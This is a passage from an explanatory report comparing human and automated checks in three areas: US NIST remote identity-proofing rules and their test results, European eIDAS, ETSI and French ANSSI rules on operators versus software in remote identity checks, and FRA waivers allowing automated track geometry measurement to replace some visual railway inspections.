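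NIST requires providers to defend against automated attacks, for example by detecting bots. It also recommends looking for unusual patterns in how often people apply. Providers must prevent rejected applicants from working out which details were correct, since this would make the next attempt easier.

### Human agents have no error limit

At levels 1 and 2, a provider may use a human agent instead of software to compare the faces. It must train its agents, including on look-alikes such as relatives and twins, assess their ability, and reassess them every year. Agents who do poorly get more training. But NIST doesn't state an error rate that these agents, or those who inspect documents, must meet.

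Human reviewers often make mistakes when they compare faces with photos. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 passport officers at their workplace in Sydney. Students approached the officers' desks, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student in front of them. The officers rejected 6% of valid photos and accepted 14% of photos of someone else. NIST's limits for software are 1% for false rejections and 0.01% for false acceptances.

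The comparison isn't exact. For each impostor photo, the researchers chose the most similar-looking person from a small group of the same sex, while software tests often pair people at random. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, demographically similar impostors raised the median system's false match rate 11-fold in DHS's 2025 tests. At that rate, software that just met NIST's limit would still accept only about 0.1% of such impostors. The officers' task was also easier than their real work in some ways, because the photos were only a few days old and a real impostor could look for a closer likeness than the researchers could find among 17 people.

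The officers' experience, which averaged more than eight years, made no difference to their accuracy. In later tests with pairs of photographs, they did about as well as students and the general public. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from people who made no errors to people who were right less than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

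Newer research has found similar error rates among ordinary people. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face* reports that the average observer errs in 10% to 30% of judgments, depending on the test. The University of Stirling's *New research suggests simple action could improve identity checks* describes a study in which people were about 80% accurate. Combining three decisions by the same person improved accuracy by around 8%, and combining decisions by three people improved it by up to 12%.

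Holding people to the same false match limit as software would be impractical. To show that they met it, by the 3/n rule, an agent would have to judge 30,000 impostor photos without accepting one, which would take more than 80 hours at ten seconds each. But a looser limit would be easy to test. If an agent rejected all 60 impostor photos in a test of about ten minutes, their miss rate on such photos would probably be below 5%. Since people differ so much in this ability, a limit like this could exclude the weakest agents, which annual training may not do.

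A person who supervises the software doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 members of the public, who judged pairs of faces first alone and then after seeing the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the system's answers made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, they did worse than they had on their own. The participants were not professionals, and the faces disappeared after two to ten seconds, so trained agents with more time might do better.

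### Where people remain in the process

Some providers search a database of faces to see whether an applicant already has an account under another name. If the search finds a match, a person must review the result before the provider can refuse to enroll the applicant, because the software may have confused two people, such as twins.

This rule protects many people. At the limit of one false result per 1,000 searches, a provider with a million applicants would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

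The software's false matches are also likely to be hard for a human reviewer, because a large database will contain people who look very much like the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists of the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport photos. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Students gave the right answer for only 45% of adults and 39% of children. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

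*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, a later study, found that examiners scored 69% on this test and people with exceptional natural ability to recognize faces scored 76%. NIST requires reviewers to have training in comparing faces, but not this level of skill. The reviewers' task may be easier than the test, since they confirm or reject a match instead of searching a list. They may also have other information, such as names and addresses.

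NIST doesn't require anyone to review the rejection when the software decides that a selfie doesn't match the applicant's own document, even though this affects more people. At the 1% limit, the software would wrongly reject 10,000 of a million genuine applicants, ten times as many as the database search would flag. NIST may treat the two checks differently because a match in the database suggests fraud, while a failed selfie may only mean that the applicant should try again.

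NIST recommends that providers offer trusted referees to people whom the automated process fails, such as people with disabilities, homeless people and victims of identity theft. Referees are specially trained agents who can consider unusual circumstances, such as a recent change of name, and accept additional evidence. They can meet the applicant in person or by video, and must record their decision and the reasons for any refusal. Providers must have a way to handle complaints about failed checks, but they don't have to offer referees. A provider could therefore follow the guidelines and still give a rejected applicant no human agent who can decide the case, unless the complaint process provides one.

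### Government tests of products

DHS has tested each part of the process separately. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, it set minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each part.

| Part of the check | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 16 | 10 met all thresholds, including 5 that met all goals |
| Checking documents | 7 | 1 met both thresholds for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections |
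| Liveness | 18, including 6 "active" systems | 2 of the 6 active systems met the 5% threshold for rejecting genuine users |

According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took part in the selfie-matching test. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users, while the best performers failed in well under 1% of cases.

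Document checking was the weakest part. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries. Only Microblink's system met both thresholds. It accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. An Incode system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries, so it would have failed NIST's 10% limit.

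In an earlier round of DHS tests, active liveness checks, which usually record a short video, had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which supports other federal agencies, tested complete products instead. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who tried five products on their own phones at home or elsewhere. Each product had to photograph the identity document, check it, take a selfie, test for liveness and compare the faces. A failure at any step counted as a rejection.

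The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected 14.3% to 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. These rates are far higher than the best results for face matching alone, so a provider that meets NIST's 1% limit for matching may still turn away a tenth of its genuine applicants. GSA planned further analysis to find which step caused the most rejections.

The true figures may be even worse, because the study left out people who gave up before trying all five products. Fatima and colleagues argue that a 10% rejection rate has to be weighed against the alternatives. Enrolling in person is less convenient, and asking only for details such as a birth date and Social Security number invites more fraud.

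To judge fairness, the researchers calculated how far a group's rejection rate could differ from a product's average by chance. One product's rejection rate was above 21.3% for Black participants and for those with the darkest skin, compared with 15.8% overall. That is at least a third higher than average, and would exceed NIST's 25% limit if the limit applied to the whole process rather than only the biometric part. Another product performed unusually well for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants.

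A product could still pass this test with a larger gap than NIST permits. The best product had a margin of 4.5 percentage points, so the researchers would have considered it fair even if it had rejected 14.9% of one group. NIST's rule would allow a rejection rate of only 13.1% for the same average. The study, with nearly 4,000 people, was therefore too small to enforce NIST's 25% limit with confidence.

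The GSA study did not report how often the products accepted impostors, so it can't show whether the product with the fewest wrongful rejections was better overall or simply more lenient. Both agencies kept the products anonymous, although some companies have revealed their own DHS results. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) identifies six vendors from a privacy assessment for the GSA study but does not match them to their results. NIST's guidelines partly address this by requiring providers to publish test results for the biometric and document software they use.

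### Attackers who adapt

A laboratory can measure how often a system accepts the fakes it was tested on, but attackers choose which fakes to use. Suppose a system faces ten kinds of fake in equal numbers. It stops every example of nine kinds but accepts 60% of the tenth. Its average acceptance rate is 6%, below NIST's limit, yet attackers who discover the weakness will succeed 60% of the time. The limit is only meaningful if testers apply it to each kind of attack separately, and even then the results don't cover kinds they didn't try.

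This protection varied widely in the earlier DHS tests. The median liveness system accepted 2% of attacks that used screens and printouts, but one system accepted 88%. A DHS laboratory that investigates real crimes helped supply the forgeries for the 2025 document tests, which makes the results more relevant to actual fraud.

Attacks also change after the test. NIST requires that independent laboratories periodically retest biometric systems, including their ability to detect attacks, and that providers monitor how well their fraud checks work. It recommends but does not require that providers hire outsiders to try to defeat those checks. Even with monitoring, a provider may never learn about an impostor who succeeded.

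Generative AI has made it easier to produce convincing fake or altered images and video of faces and documents. Attackers can insert these into the data stream instead of showing them to the camera, which is called injection. NIST warns that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to some form of these attacks, including video calls with a human agent. Comparing the applicant's face with the document photo doesn't help if the fake resembles the document's owner. Liveness checks make such attacks harder, but NIST considers the checks insufficient.

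NIST's 7% limit covers fakes presented to the camera. NIST sets no equivalent limit for injected media, but providers must check images for manipulation and for signs that they didn't come from a real camera. Providers must also test their detection software on available forgeries, record how many it misses, and give the results on request to the organizations that rely on their checks. NIST recommends human review to catch the software's errors. For video calls, providers must train agents to notice delays or inconsistent skin tone, and to ask applicants to do something unexpected, such as move an object in front of their face.

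Human review adds less protection if the same fake can deceive both the software and the agent. Agents can also deliberately help an impostor, so NIST requires controls against staff collusion. At level 3, the provider requires an agent and also controls the location and equipment, which makes it much harder to insert a fake between the camera and the person or software judging the image.

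## Identity checks in Europe: where a human operator is still required

The European standard for issuing qualified electronic signatures requires an operator to examine any printed document that an applicant shows to a camera. Software may make the whole decision only if it can read digitally signed data, usually from a chip in the document. NIST, by contrast, lets software approve a photographed driver's license without human review.

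### From physical presence to "a high level of confidence"

The standard covers trust service providers, companies that issue the digital certificates used for electronic signatures. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. An impostor who obtains a certificate in someone else's name could therefore sign a loan agreement as that person.

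The original 2014 regulation allowed remote identification by methods that a member state recognized, if an independent assessor, called a conformity assessment body, confirmed that they were as reliable as physical presence. Remote methods were therefore compared with a person checking a document in person, but the regulation did not require anyone to measure how often that person made mistakes. Makers of injectable drugs, who must also match human performance, measure it with the Knapp test.

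Without a measured benchmark, practice varied. Eurosmart (2021), an industry association, reported that providers verified identities in very different ways, some more secure than others. ILNAS, the Luxembourg agency that supervises trust services, accepted video identification that met either its own criteria or the French ones. Armata and Elfors (2022), who both worked for IDnow, a company that sells identity checks, argued in *ETSI ESI Activity and Identity Proofing for Trust Service Subjects* that "equivalent to physical presence" had become an insufficient benchmark and that this increased the risk of fraud.

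The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave a more precise definition in *Prestataires de vérification d’identité à distance* (2021). At the "substantial" level, a remote check must be as reliable as a face-to-face check for access to a service, done for example by someone with general training in comparing faces and spotting forgeries but no elaborate tools. At the "high" level, it must be as reliable as the check done before a state issues an identity document, for example by someone with anti-fraud training and special equipment. Physical presence can therefore mean quite different standards of checking, but ANSSI gives no error rate for either.

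The EU amended the regulation in 2024. According to the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider can identify an applicant in four ways:

- through the European Digital Identity Wallet, an official identity app, or another electronic identity at the highest assurance level
- through an existing qualified signature or seal
- in person
- by another method that identifies the person with "a high level of confidence", as confirmed by a conformity assessment body

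The last option covers remote checks of identity documents, and no longer mentions equivalence to physical presence. The law now requires a level of confidence instead of a comparison with human reviewers, but does not specify that level as a number. Providers that already had qualified status could keep using the old methods until May 2026.

From August 19, 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes part of a technical standard the reference for these checks. The standard is *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). *ETSI TS 119 461*, a guide from the vendor Innovatrics, describes a successor that was still in draft in July 2026. The regulation names the 2025 version, so adopting the successor would take an amendment.

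### Who checks the document and who compares the faces

ETSI calls a remote session attended if an operator supervises it live while the applicant shows their face and document. In an unattended session, software guides the applicant, although a person may examine the recording afterwards. In a manual process, operators check the document and compare the applicant's face with the document's photo. In an automated process, software does both, and a hybrid process uses both operators and software.

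The standard has a baseline level, at which providers must consider skilled attackers, and an extended level, at which they must consider highly skilled ones. The baseline level was meant for the 2014 rules, while qualified certificates under the amended regulation require the extended level.

| Session | Document | Who checks the document | Who compares the faces | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
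| Attended | Printed | Operator | Operator | Baseline |
| Attended | Printed | Operator and software | Operator, with or without software | Extended |
| Attended | Digital | Software | Operator, with or without software | Extended |
| Unattended | Printed | Operator, with or without software | Operator | Baseline |
| Unattended | Printed | Operator and software | Operator and software | Extended |
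| Unattended | Digital | Software | Operator | Baseline |
| Unattended | Digital | Software | Software, with or without operator | Extended |

A remote check can reach the extended level with software alone, but not with people alone. Examining a printed document is the only task that always needs a person. ETSI lets providers devise their own processes if they show that they have dealt with the risks, but for qualified certificates they must follow a listed process.

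When the applicant comes in person, however, operators may do everything by hand, even at the extended level. If software makes the decision, at least one operator must still be on site, and the system must alert them when something unexpected happens. Unattended remote checks have no such requirement, although impostors are harder to catch remotely.

An applicant with a printed document must hold it in front of a camera and record a video of each relevant side. A still photo is not enough. The provider must verify at least three security features, including two that change appearance with the viewing angle, such as holograms. Documents with fewer than two of these angle-dependent features are excluded. ETSI recommends varying which features the provider checks, so that forgers can't concentrate on a few. Operators need training at least once a year, tools for enlarging details and enough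 time to reach a judgment.

For faces at the extended level, an unattended hybrid process can combine operator and software in two ways. Both can judge every case, and the process fails if they disagree. Or the software can decide first, and an operator takes over if it "does not yield a reliable match". The second option can be much weaker, even though it sounds like an extra safeguard. Suppose the software performs at NIST's limits, operators accept 10% of impostors and reject 5% of genuine applicants, and their errors are independent.

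| Who decides (invented example) | Impostors accepted | Genuine applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.01% | 1% |
| Software and operator must both accept | 0.001% | 5.95% |
| Operator decides whenever the software finds no match | About 10% | 0.05% |

In the last row, nearly every impostor reaches the operator, so the operator's error rate becomes the error rate of the whole process. A provider can avoid this by letting the software reject clear mismatches and sending operators only borderline cases. Testing the complete process would reveal the problem, and ETSI requires providers to set goals for wrong acceptances and rejections and to test against them regularly.

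ETSI lets providers set their own targets for face matching and for detecting fake faces, whereas NIST sets numerical limits. The targets must be at least as good as industry best practice. ETSI says it gives no figure for fake faces because the technology is improving quickly. This keeps the standard from becoming outdated, but leaves assessors to decide what best practice is. Accredited laboratories must test each provider's defenses against fake faces and injected video by the end of 2026, and at least every two years after that.

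The Commission added a requirement that a provider's target error rates for full automation be no higher than its targets for hybrid checks, if it has any. This resembles the "No decrease" clause in the draft rules for drug manufacturing, but it is weaker because it compares targets instead of measured results, and a company that has never used operators has no hybrid target to match.

### Why a chip can replace the operator

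An operator who examines a printed passport has to judge whether the hologram moves correctly and the print looks right, often through a phone camera in poor light. The passport's chip makes this judgment unnecessary. When a state issues a passport, it calculates a short digital fingerprint of the data on the chip, including the holder's photo, and signs it with a secret key. Software can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a forger has changed the name or photo.

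Checking a document's digital signature gives a yes or no that doesn't depend on lighting or experience, and an operator looking at the same data could add little. ETSI therefore lets software accept a document without an operator, but only if the signature is valid. ETSI also lets software compare the applicant's face with the photo, although this comparison involves uncertainty. In US government tests, software did much better at matching faces than at checking documents, which supports this division of labor.

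A valid signature shows that the data are genuine, but an attacker could have copied them from someone else's chip and injected the copy into the process. ETSI requires protection against this, and warns that it may be difficult to do reliably if the chip doesn't support clone detection. A stolen passport also has a valid signature, so if a practical online service exists, providers must check whether the issuer has revoked the document.

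Another danger is a morphed photo, which blends the faces of two or more people so that each of them may match it. Some countries let applicants bring their own photo, so a state could unknowingly sign a morphed one. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that face-matching software look for morphs. ETSI also notes that a morph can deceive both operators and software.

### France: software may refuse but not approve

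ANSSI requires more human involvement than ETSI. Its scheme, known by the French initials PVID, covers remote checks for trust services, electronic identities and businesses subject to money-laundering rules, such as banks opening accounts. ANSSI explains in *Publication of the requirement rule set for remote identity verification service providers* that remote checks face added risks from deepfakes, injected data and repeated attempts on a massive scale.

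ANSSI requires both software and people to verify an applicant. In what the agency calls a hybrid service, only an operator can approve the applicant, after validating the software's results and making their own check, even if the chip's signature is valid. But if the software finds that the chip is not authentic, it must reject the applicant without involving an operator. AutoPap, by contrast, could clear a smear alone but had to send suspicious ones to a person.

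In France, providers at the high level must use the document's chip and confirm with the issuing state that the document is valid. If they cannot do both, they must refuse the document. The operator's review therefore supplements the chip check but cannot replace it.

ANSSI also regulates what happens when the operator and the software disagree. If an operator approves someone the software would have rejected, the provider must alert a specialist in document or biometric fraud. If an operator rejects someone the software would have approved, the provider must record the case for analysis. A regulator would want evidence of whether operators catch fraud that software misses before removing operators. These records could provide it, but they would not identify impostors whom both accepted.

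To find such errors, providers must test the service with attempted impersonations at least once a year and measure wrong acceptances and rejections. If the results are worse than the rates in its own policy, the provider must immediately report an incident to ANSSI. Certification lasts at most two years.

The scheme still appears to be in use, since Docaposte (2026), a French provider, published an updated policy for its PVID service in July. It is less clear how the operator requirement will fit with the EU standard from August 2027. ETSI acknowledges that national law can restrict which processes a provider may use, but the amended EU regulation no longer makes remote methods depend on national recognition. The French scheme also has a separate basis in the money-laundering rules.

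### Germany and the weaknesses that people and software share

Germany also relied on live operators. A 2017 circular from BaFin, the financial regulator, let banks use video identification to meet money-laundering rules if a trained employee conducted the call. For trust services, a German law of the same year let the Federal Network Agency provisionally recognize innovative methods for up to two years, after an assessor had confirmed that they were equally secure. Automated video identification might be approved this way. The regulator can learn from real use during a provisional period only if someone looks for impostors who were accepted.

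In July 2025, the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, set out their shared concerns in ANSSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*. The paper covers remote identity checks on applicants for the European Digital Identity Wallet. A mistake at this stage can lead to others, because an impostor who obtains a wallet could use it to get a qualified certificate without another document check.

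The agencies warn that fake documents and faces may get past both human and automated checks. States design identity documents mainly for inspection in person, with features such as raised surfaces, tiny print and inks that react to ultraviolet light. Nobody can properly verify these features on video. An attacker also controls the lighting, camera angle and resolution, and can repeat the attack remotely with little risk of arrest.

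A second reviewer adds little protection if the video doesn't contain the evidence of forgery. Suppose software and an operator each miss 10% of forged documents. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are forgeries that leave no visible trace on video, both will miss that 5%, and together they will let through about 5.3% of forged documents. More operator training or better software could reduce only the other 0.3%.

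The paper therefore recommends reading the chip wherever possible instead of adding more human review. It also criticizes the common use of software to read the printed text from an image. Poor focus or lighting can introduce errors into the person's official data, and attackers may be able to exploit this.

### The case for full automation

Companies that sell identity checks have commercial reasons to remove operators. Software can answer within seconds at any hour, while ANSSI allows up to 96 hours for a result, which leaves time for an operator to review the recording later. There is also a safety argument for removing operators, because people often made mistakes in the face-matching experiments described earlier. An operator who mostly confirms the software's verdict may add cost and delay without stopping many impostors.

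The agencies' concern about repeated attacks is a serious counterargument. A forger who finds a fake that the software accepts can use it many times before anyone notices, whereas an operator might recognize the same background or flaw in the tenth document. This benefit depends on how the provider assigns the work. ETSI recommends assigning printed documents to operators at random, which makes it harder for an applicant to reach a corrupt operator but may also leave each operator with too few of the fakes to spot a pattern.

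The chip rule settles much of this dispute because it allows full automation where the software has the best evidence about the document. However, some countries restrict access to the chips in national identity cards, so a private company may be legally barred from reading a card that would be safe to check automatically. The cardholder then needs another document, an electronic identity, an operator or a visit in person.

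Automating checks of printed documents would require better evidence that software can detect forgeries on video. In July 2025 the Commission ordered tests of providers' defenses against forged and manipulated documents, to be carried out by accredited laboratories or national authorities where these have been designated. The first tests are due by August 19, 2027, and then every two years. But ANSSI and BSI found no standard for testing document checks on video, although one existed for biometrics, and they urged member states to ensure that assessors can legally carry out sufficient tests.

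## Railway track in the United States: automated measurement in place of some visual inspections

In the earlier cases, the machine checked for the same problems as the person, in the same vial, slide or photograph. On American railways, the machine measures the position of the rails and cannot detect most of the other problems that inspectors look for. Even so, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, now lets railroads that use it skip one of the two visual inspections otherwise required each week. The replacement is partial, since an inspector still checks the track every week.

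The inspection rules date from 1971, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. An inspector walks along the track, or drives over it slowly enough to see its condition, usually in a truck with an extra set of steel wheels. Lines with fast, heavy or passenger traffic generally need two inspections a week.

### What people and machines can detect

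Track geometry includes the distance between the rails (the gauge), their relative height, and how far each rail bends or dips. Optical and inertial sensors on a railcar measure these while the train is moving, and newer systems need no crew. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives a tolerance of 0.04 inches for gauge. An inspector with good hand tools is more likely to be accurate to an eighth of an inch. Inspectors in a moving truck easily see large deviations but would have to stop to measure small ones.

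A train can also derail because ties have broken, spikes are missing, water has washed out the track bed or something is lying on the rails. Geometry equipment doesn't detect these problems directly, although it may measure the effect once the rails have moved. The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' trade group, concedes in its *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) that people are better at judging vegetation and the places where trains switch lines. After an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, federal accident investigators warned that automated inspection should not replace physical examination of the track by a person. Twelve senators quoted this warning in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025).

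The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) is a rare direct comparison of visual and automated track inspection. At each of two sites, in Virginia and Texas, four inspectors rode over the track and pressed a button wherever they saw deterioration. An automated system that measures track geometry made four runs over the same track, and trained staff removed its false alarms. An independent consultant then set the reference standard by examining the flagged places and looking for others.

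Overall, the inspectors and the geometry system were equally good at telling deteriorated track from sound track. The inspectors did better across all the places that needed maintenance, while the geometry system did better on geometry problems that threatened safety. Both missed many problems. The test may have understated how well each performs, because the inspectors were encouraged to stay in their truck and the geometry system rode on a truck that doesn't press the track down as a railcar does. Since each was better at finding different problems, the results support adding geometry runs more clearly than they support dropping visual inspections.

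### The union's 26% and the industry's 200 to one

BMWED, the union that represents track workers, says automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. This figure appears to count types of defect rather than defects found, so it would not reflect how common or dangerous each type is. An earlier BMWED statement refers to a quarter of the defects in the federal track standards. FRA's limits for the equipment cover six geometry measures, and the twelve senators counted 17 other kinds of problem, so the 26% may be six divided by the total of 23.

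The industry's fact sheet says that automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspection in one test. Judge Jerry Smith's federal appeals court opinion in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2023) gives the same ratio and attributes it to FRA's findings from a test by BNSF. The opinion also gives BNSF's own figures of 4.54 defects per 100 miles for automated inspection and 0.01 for visual inspection, a ratio of 454 to one.

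BNSF's figure for human inspectors almost certainly covers only geometry defects. In April 2026, inspectors at another railroad, CSX, found 252 defects of all kinds in 56,989 miles, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). That is 0.44 per 100 miles, 44 times BNSF's figure.

Three railroads submitted records from before they reduced visual inspections, and the union's summaries of these allow a fairer comparison.

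| Railroad | All defects found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Defects found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 8,039 | 172 | 814 |

People found about ten times as many defects in total as the machines did. The machines found nearly five times as many geometry defects as people did, which is far below 200 to one. Only about 2% of the defects that people found were geometry defects, so by this count the machines cover much less of the inspectors' work than the union's 26% suggests.

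For severe geometry defects on BNSF's track, the result was reversed. People found at least 42 and machines found ten, possibly because people pass more often and so are more likely to reach a suddenly developing defect first. A miss rate can't be calculated from any of these counts, because nobody independently established how many defects there were. The union also notes that the same defect can appear in the records several times.

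### Test programs and refusals

Railroads may run geometry equipment as often as they like, but they need FRA's permission to do fewer visual inspections than its rules require. Federal law allows the agency to waive a safety rule if the waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety".

In September 2018, FRA approved a BNSF test program covering 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, and it later approved programs at five other large railroads. In each phase of a program, the railroad ran the automated equipment more often and was allowed to do fewer visual inspections. It had to meet safety limits before starting the next phase. FRA inspectors made baseline inspections and checked reported defects on the track. By late 2021, no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on the test routes. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because derailments caused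 by track are rare everywhere. FRA counted only 382 reportable ones nationwide in 2020.

In January 2021 FRA extended BNSF's relief to its 4,635-mile network of track between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF later reported that geometry defects there had fallen by 63% between 2020 and a three-month period in 2021, according to *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. Norfolk Southern reduced its defect rate nearly fivefold in its own test, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. These gains don't show that the skipped inspections were unnecessary, because measuring the track by machine more often and repairing the defects it finds would reduce geometry defects even if people inspected as often as before.

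BNSF then asked to add another 4,717 miles, including its Chicago–Seattle route. FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still studying the question. FRA also turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern that year.

### What the court required FRA to ask

BNSF challenged the refusal in the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In March 2023 the court found that FRA had "barely articulated any basis at all" for its decision and sent the case back. FRA refused again in June with a longer explanation, partly because BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety. The advisory committee's work ended in March 2024 without agreement. That June the court ordered FRA to expand the waiver, in an opinion Smith wrote for two of the three judges (*BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, 2024).

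The majority held that FRA had used the wrong legal test. The law requires a waiver to be "consistent with" railroad safety, so BNSF didn't have to show that safety would improve. The distinction resembles the one between non-inferiority and superiority, but neither the law nor the court sets a margin for how many additional missed defects would be consistent with safety.

The court did agree with FRA that, because BNSF can use automated inspection without a waiver, the comparison is between automation with full visual inspection and automation with less of it. The 63% fall in geometry defects is therefore weak evidence for the waiver, since most of that benefit might be available without it.

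This comparison also shows why FRA's test was hard to pass. If the equipment runs equally often with or without a waiver, dropping a visual inspection removes a chance to find a defect. A waiver could then improve safety only indirectly, for example if inspectors spent the time they saved at riskier places or were less exposed to passing trains.

Without a waiver, however, a railroad might not run the equipment as often. If it offered monthly runs only in exchange for fewer visual inspections, refusing the waiver would realistically mean keeping all the visual inspections but having less automated measurement. If the runs were compulsory, the railroad could not bargain with them. In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed requiring geometry measurement on most main lines, in addition to the existing inspections. Its administrator, Amit Bose, said in a statement quoted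 by METRO Magazine that workers who inspect by eye "remain essential".

The majority faulted FRA for not explaining why it had changed its position, but the judges did not determine that fewer inspections would be safe. FRA had argued that the equipment cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, ties and switches, yet it had considered the same concerns in 2021 and still granted the earlier waiver. The majority also read that waiver as a promise to expand it if BNSF met certain conditions, and described the results as "an unqualified success".

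Judge James Graves agreed that FRA had not justified its refusal, but dissented from the order to grant the waiver. Graves thought that meeting the conditions entitled BNSF only to apply for an expansion. BNSF had not reduced visual inspections as far as the waiver allowed, so Graves was persuaded by FRA's argument that it could not fully judge the railroad's performance. Graves also noted that the harm from fewer inspections could take years to appear, and that weather and terrain on the northern route might matter. Graves's position is stronger on the evidence, because success with more inspections than the waiver required doesn't show what would happen with fewer.

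### The waiver of December 2025

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads requested a waiver for its members. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on December 5 and opened the waiver to all railroads.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry runs | At least one a month | At least one a month |
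| Time allowed to act on a defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time allowed to act on a severe defect | 48 hours | None |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months outside the limits | From the next inspection week |

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sorts track into classes, and a higher class allows faster trains but requires better geometry. A defect is a geometry problem that makes the track unfit for its class. A defect counts as severe if trains would have to slow to the limit for track at least two classes lower.

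FRA chose weekly inspections because they were the most common arrangement in the test programs, and it wanted railroads to demonstrate them widely before it considered further reductions. The interval matters more when inspectors often miss a problem. Suppose a defect appears at a random time and an inspector has an independent 50% chance of noticing it on each visit. The defect would remain for an average of about five days with two visits a week, 10.5 days with one visit a week, and about 23 days with two visits a month. Monthly geometry runs would shorten the delay for some defects, but not for a broken tie that hasn't yet moved the rails.

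Between measurement and repair, a trained employee must also review all the data and may discard a reading only if it is erroneous. The time limits start when this employee validates the defect, so a slow review could leave a dangerous defect in place. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it.

Someone must then go to the track and verify each defect the machine reports. At CSX, inspectors could not confirm 33% of the machine's findings in the April 2026 data. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train. Measuring unloaded track by hand is therefore an imperfect reference standard.

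Railroads must send FRA monthly reports on inspections, defects, repairs and derailments, and the agency publishes them with its own analysis. They must also report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however minor the damage. The waiver lasts five years, and FRA will decide after the first year whether to allow fewer visual inspections. It can pause the waiver for a railroad at any time over safety concerns, even if the railroad has met every condition.

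### The reversion rule

A railroad can inspect once a week only while its geometry runs find at most 2.0 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested. The railroad must calculate both rates by the Saturday after a run. If either exceeds its limit, twice-weekly inspections resume the following week and continue until both rates are back within the limits.

Under this reversion rule, human review resumes without FRA having to show that anyone has been harmed. The railroads' proposal would have allowed reduced inspections to continue through two consecutive months of poor results. FRA rejected this because defects above the limits indicate that the railroad isn't maintaining its track properly. A railroad could realistically exceed the limits, since the 4.54 defects per 100 miles that BNSF once reported would be more than twice the permitted rate.

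However, the limits apply to the condition of the track, not to how often the machine misses defects. If a sensor gradually stopped detecting defects, the reported defect rate would fall and the railroad would appear to be doing better. FRA's main protections against this are its technical requirements for the equipment and its right to run its own measuring cars over the same track.

The rule also leaves out problems that only people can find. If broken ties became more common after a railroad halved its visual inspections, neither rate would necessarily change. In 2021, FRA's safety metrics for BNSF included a measure of defects found by visual inspection. The new waiver requires railroads to report these defects, but an increase doesn't automatically bring back the second inspection.

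Averaging can hide local problems too. Railroads choose how to group their lines, and CSX put all 40 of its waiver lines, with 4,516 miles of track, into one group. A single run over these lines could find 90 defects, four of them severe, without exceeding either limit, even if every defect was on the same short line. In a 500-mile group, one severe defect would exceed the limit. But a railroad with a large group also has more to lose, because exceeding a limit ends the relief on every line in the group.

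A railroad could also lower its reported defect rate without repairing anything by imposing a temporary speed limit before a measurement run and lifting it afterwards, because slower trains are allowed on worse track. FRA explicitly prohibits this.

### Learning about withdrawal without withdrawing

FRA points out in its decision that if a railroad doesn't reduce visual inspections, its data cannot show that reducing them is safe. Several railroads in the test programs had never gone below the required frequency. Years of testing therefore produced useful evidence about geometry equipment, but much less about the effect of reducing visual inspections.

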